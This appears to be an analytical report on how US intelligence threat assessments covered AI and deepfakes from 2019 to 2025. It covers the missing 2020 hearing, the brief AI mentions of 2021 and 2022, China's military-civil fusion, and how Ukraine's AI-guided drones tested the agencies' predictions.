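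The fake video of Zelensky failed. The head didn't match the body, the voice sounded wrong, and Zelensky quickly posted a genuine video dismissing it. Ukrainian officials had also warned the public two weeks earlier to expect such a fake. Its failure is weaker evidence of how people would respond to a better fake of someone who can't reply to the whole country within the hour.

A more worrying case occurred in Slovakia, an American ally, in September 2023. Two days before a parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result or publicly established that a foreign government made it.

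In September 2024, six weeks before the presidential election, the ODNI said that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other foreign actor, but that AI had sped up influence operations without revolutionizing them. US officials also blamed Russia for a staged video in which a performer falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. The best-known deepfake of the campaign, a January robocall that imitated Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, came from an American political consultant, much as Watts had expected.

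This record supports the view that people overstated the threat to elections, at least in the short run. Foreign propagandists could already use stolen documents, actors, misleading edits and false stories that people wanted to believe, so the difficulty of forging video was never their main obstacle. The criticism applies much more to Sasse's warning of a "catastrophic" attack and Schiff's scenarios than to Coats's sentence, which predicted only that adversaries would "probably" try and was, if anything, too cautious.

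Coats's warning came well before the Zelensky video and before the tools were in wide use. By September 2023, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency were warning that fake media had become easier and cheaper to mass-produce. But Coats was hardly ahead of the discussion. Members of Congress had already asked him about deepfakes, and Vanian's article mentions a February 2018 report by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere that described fake videos of state leaders.

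Coats's sentence also covered only influence campaigns, but deepfakes have since become a common tool for impersonating people in private. Klepper (2025), in *Creating realistic deepfakes is getting easier than ever*, reported that a series of deepfakes had impersonated senior Trump administration officials and that criminal gangs were using the technology against companies. By July 2026 the Senate's aging committee was hearing about forged calls from relatives. Ferraro testified to the committee that nearly anyone could get the technology, often for free.

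## 2020 to 2022: a missing year, then short mentions tied to China and Russia

Coats's January 2019 statement was the last public threat assessment for more than two years. At that month's hearing, he and Haspel contradicted President Trump by saying Iran was still complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement. Coats also said North Korea was unlikely to give up its nuclear weapons completely. The next day, Trump called intelligence officials "passive and naive" about Iran and wrote, "Perhaps Intelligence should go back to school!", according to CNN's *Intelligence officials ask Congress not to hold threats hearings after angering Trump* (2020). Coats left office in August 2019, and Joseph Maguire became acting director.

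In January 2020, a source told CNN that officials from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had quietly asked both intelligence committees not to hold the usual public hearings. The source still expected the written report to come out. Schiff invited Maguire to testify on 12 February, but the Friday before, a committee official confirmed that there would be no public hearing the following week, according to CBS News' *House intel briefing on worldwide threat assessment delayed*.

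The written report did not appear either. *The Trump Administration Is Stalling an Intel Report* (Walcott, 2020) cited two officials who had read the final draft and said it warned that the United States was unprepared for a global pandemic. The article came out on 9 March, two days before the World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic. By then Trump had replaced Maguire with Richard Grenell, a political ally, after a disagreement over Russian meddling in the 2020 election. At the end of July, Responsible Statecraft (2020) reported that the agencies under Grenell had resisted any public testimony and that nothing had changed since.

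The ODNI didn't explain the delay, so the link to Trump's anger comes from press reports. His anger is still the most likely reason for the missing hearing. Officials made their request in mid-January, before COVID-19 had disrupted anything in Washington, so the disease can't explain the request, though it may have made the hearing easier to drop. The evidence about the written report is weaker, since nobody in January was discussing whether to withhold it.

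Nobody has established what the 2020 draft said about AI. Walcott lists the shrinking American lead in AI among the concerns of the annual assessments but does not attribute it to that draft. During this gap, in mid-2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, and reported that people could tell its short news articles from human ones only about 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

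### A legal duty and a new layout

Publishing the assessment was a custom until December 2020, when Congress made it a duty. Section 617 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) requires the director to send a report on worldwide threats to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday of each February. The report must be unclassified, and the director may add a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods. If the committees ask, the director must also testify about the report in an open session.

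Although the section doesn't order the ODNI to publish anything, a director would find it hard to keep an unclassified document from the public after sending it to four committees, and harder still after answering questions about it on television. The hearings have continued, and the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Hearing* (2026) is from the March 2026 hearing.

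The first report under the law was due on 1 February 2021, eleven days after Avril Haines took office as President Biden's director of national intelligence. ODNI released it about ten weeks late, on 13 April, according to its *2021 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021). The 2022 edition is dated 7 February, its deadline, but ODNI's *2022 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) gives 8 March as the release date.

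The layout had also changed. Earlier editions began with global topics such as cyber threats and terrorism, then went through the regions. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2021) opens with a chapter each on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, then covers the pandemic, climate change, emerging technology, cyber threats, drugs and migration as "transnational issues". According to the foreword, the agencies discuss technology and weapons of mass destruction mainly in the chapters on "threat actors, such as China and Russia".

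All three mentions of AI in the 2021 assessment are in the section on emerging technology, on page 20, and none is in the chapters on China and Russia.

### Three sentences in 2021

The three sentences that mention AI total 105 words, the lowest count so far and about a fifth lower than in 2019. Even this count overstates the coverage of AI, because each sentence mentions it only as an example.

In the first, the agencies write that advances in computing, biotechnology, AI and manufacturing "warrant extra attention" because new technologies are spreading quickly and giving small groups and individuals, as well as governments, more sophisticated capabilities. They make no forecast here that anyone could later check.

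The second is about China, which the agencies say is focusing on technologies it considers critical to its military and economic future. They list AI with biotechnology and advanced computing as "broad enabling technologies", meaning ones that improve many other things. Just before this, they say that China aims to lead in various emerging technologies by 2030, which is also the target year in its 2017 AI plan.

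The third is about Russia, which sees advanced science and technology as a national security priority but lacks money and people. According to the agencies, limited resources have forced it to concentrate its own research on a few technologies, "such as military applications of AI". The sentence thus describes a Russian weakness as well as a priority, although the foreword says the document leaves out adversaries' vulnerabilities.

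The judgement about Russia has proved fairly accurate. Russia has put AI into weapons during its war in Ukraine but has depended on foreign parts to do so. In 2025, for example, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that used AI to find targets and ran on a computer module from the American company Nvidia.

These short sentences named China and Russia as countries pursuing AI, which the longer passages of 2016 to 2019 never did.

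### Military-civil fusion

The 2021 assessment calls China the main strategic competitor in technology because China has a well-funded, comprehensive plan to acquire and use technology. Part of that plan is military-civil fusion, a national strategy to remove barriers between China's civilian economy and its armed forces. The government funds research for both civilian and military use, opens defense contracts to private companies, and encourages universities and military institutes to share people and laboratories.

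AI suits this strategy well because the same methods often work in both civilian and military settings. A company might train software to recognize delivery vans in traffic camera footage, and much the same software, trained on different images, could recognize missile launchers in satellite photographs. If the army can use the company's engineers and methods, it doesn't need to develop its own from scratch. An American investor or university working with the company may then be helping the army without knowing it.

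The agencies mention the strategy alongside China's National Intelligence Law, which they say requires all Chinese entities to share technology and information with the military, intelligence and security services. The 2017 law is vaguer than that. It requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, but doesn't spell out a general duty to hand over technology.

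At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021) hearing, Senator Bob Casey asked whether China's fusion strategy put American supply chains at risk. Haines answered that China could direct its private sector in ways the United States does not, which gave it a short-term advantage. She doubted that the advantage would last, because the American system was more flexible. The written assessment includes her point about China's advantage but not her doubt that it would last.

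### Two sentences in 2022

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) mentions AI in two sentences totaling 130 words. Both sentences are long and about technology in general, so the rise from 2021 doesn't mean the agencies had more to say about AI. They appear in a section called "Innovative Use of New Technology", well after the country chapters.

The first lists AI, biotechnology, robotics and automation, and smart materials and manufacturing as fields in which the line between commercial and military work is blurring. The agencies also say that global competition and the merging of once separate fields are spreading new technology around the world and shortening the time it takes to develop. Coats had said much the same about commercial and military technology in 2019, though not about AI specifically.

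In the second, the agencies predict that some technologies, including hypersonic weapons and "nascent efforts to operationalize military AI", will "probably" stay with great powers and wealthier states. Operationalizing AI here means turning it from an experiment into equipment and routines that troops use. The agencies contrast these technologies with cheaper ones, from cyber tools to air and sea drones, which weaker countries and nonstate groups could use to achieve "even strategic-level effects".

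The two sentences are in tension. If commercial companies are developing AI and the technology is spreading globally, it is hard to see why military uses of it would stay with a few rich countries. The drafters may have had in mind large, expensive systems that combine data from satellites, ships and aircraft, but they wrote "military AI" without that limit.

Unlike the 2021 edition, the 2022 edition doesn't connect AI with any country. Its chapters on China and Russia don't mention AI. The China chapter repeats that China is the top threat to American technological competitiveness and says that it leads the world in surveilling and censoring its own population. The Russia chapter covers missiles, electronic warfare and antisatellite weapons.

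### Influence operations without deepfakes

Both editions discuss influence operations at length, again without mentioning deepfakes. In 2021 the agencies describe Russia's efforts to affect three American elections, China's pressure on American political figures and Iran's threatening messages to voters. In 2022 they add that Russia will look for new ways around technology companies' measures against disinformation. They give no examples of these new ways, though machine-made images, sound or text would be an obvious candidate.

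At the April 2021 hearing, Rubio still named deepfakes first in a list of tools that adversaries could use without legal or moral restraint. Omitting them was defensible, though, since deepfakes had played no significant part in the 2020 election and the agencies had more effective methods to describe. The omission soon looked dated, as the fake video of Zelensky appeared eight days after the ODNI released the 2022 text.

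### Why AI got so little space

The new layout is the simplest explanation, but it works only for cyber threats, not for AI. Haines gave a version of it when Senator James Risch complained at the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing that the section on cyber threats was too short. She replied that the drafters had debated where to put the emphasis and had covered cyber threats under the individual countries, so a short section didn't mean a low priority. All four country chapters of 2021 discuss cyber threats, but none mentions AI.

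Length doesn't explain much either. The 2021 assessment is about as long as the 2018 one, which had an 88-word bullet entirely about AI. The pandemic and climate change together took up about three pages in 2021, which left less space for other topics, but one more sentence on Chinese AI would have fitted. Ukraine is an even weaker explanation. The 2022 assessment uses information up to 21 January, a month before the invasion, and its warning that Russia is preparing to attack, with more than 100,000 troops nearby, takes up only a few sentences.

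The introductions to both editions say that they focus on the most direct and serious threats "during the next year", which probably matters more. *Global Trends 2040*, which the National Intelligence Council (the part of the ODNI responsible for long-range analysis) published a few days before the 2021 assessment, looks two decades ahead and covers AI much more fully. It distinguishes narrow AI from artificial general intelligence, as Clapper had in 2016, and predicts that AI will affect almost every aspect of life by 2040. So the agencies had fuller views on AI that month, but published them in the long-range report.

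But the drafters didn't apply the one-year limit consistently. They looked further ahead for some subjects, though mostly not for AI. The 2022 chapter on climate change discusses risks after 2030 and forecasts out to 2040, and the technology section itself begins with trends that will shape "the next decades".

Officials' other statements make it hard to believe that AI was simply a low priority. Haines told senators in April 2021 that the country needed to focus on competition in seven technical areas, including AI. William Burns, the CIA director, said that technology was at the core of the rivalry with China and that nearly a third of his agency's workforce worked mainly on technology and cyber issues. Warner worried that China would try to dominate AI as it had tried to dominate 5G.

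Six months later, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, another part of the ODNI, narrowed its work on protecting advanced technology to five sectors: AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, semiconductors and autonomous systems. Axios (2021) reported that the center was starting a campaign to warn American companies and researchers about foreign spying. In its guidance, the center went far beyond "warrant extra attention" and argued that these sectors could decide "whether America remains the world's leading superpower".

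The difference in audience explains some of this. A company that knows China wants its AI research can check its partners and protect its data, so giving it details makes sense. Secrecy may explain more of it. At the 2021 hearing, Senator Roy Blunt pointed out that AI needs a steady supply of data to train on, and asked about Chinese plans for 138 commercial satellites that could photograph the globe every ten minutes. Haines said that China was seeking leadership in space and left the details for the closed session.

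The agencies seem to have considered AI important to long-term competition but not yet an immediate threat that deserved its own paragraph. That view was reasonable in early 2021 but harder to defend by early 2022, after their own counterintelligence center had described the stakes in such strong terms.

### The assessments after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ODNI (2023) published the next assessment on 8 March 2023. In it, the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were developing and spreading faster than companies and governments could set rules for them. Coats had made a similar point in 2018 about new technology in general.

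The agencies mentioned deepfakes again in 2024. They wrote that Russia was using AI to make them and was learning to fool experts, and that China was experimenting with generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, in its influence operations. This was current activity, whereas Coats had predicted only that adversaries would try to use deepfakes.

The 2025 assessment made the strongest claims about AI in China. The agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also expected China's military to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to create fake news and imitate people online.

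### Whether military AI stayed with the great powers

Ukraine is a good test of the 2022 prediction because it was neither a great power nor wealthy, with income per person under $5,000 in 2021. Yet within three weeks of the invasion, its defense ministry was using facial recognition from the American company Clearview AI, which could help identify the dead. Ukrainian officers also used software from Palantir, another American company, to combine satellite images, drone video and other reports when looking for targets.

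Both companies came from a great power, and Ukraine got a great deal of foreign help, so their example may still fit the prediction. The small attack drones that Ukrainian companies later equipped with AI themselves are harder to reconcile with it. A pilot normally steers such a drone by radio, and Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred meters. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks the target across video frames and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses contact.

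This requires only a camera and a small, cheap computer. It is much less ambitious than a system that runs a whole battle, where the richest militaries still have a large advantage. But it is military AI in everyday use, by a much poorer country than the agencies had expected to use it.

The other half of the agencies' sentence proved very accurate. Ukraine used inexpensive naval drones to damage and sink Russian warships and to help push much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea, which is close to a textbook case of a weaker country achieving strategic effects with cheap equipment. The agencies' mistake was to treat AI and cheap drones as separate categories, because within about two years Ukrainian companies were putting AI in cheap drones.
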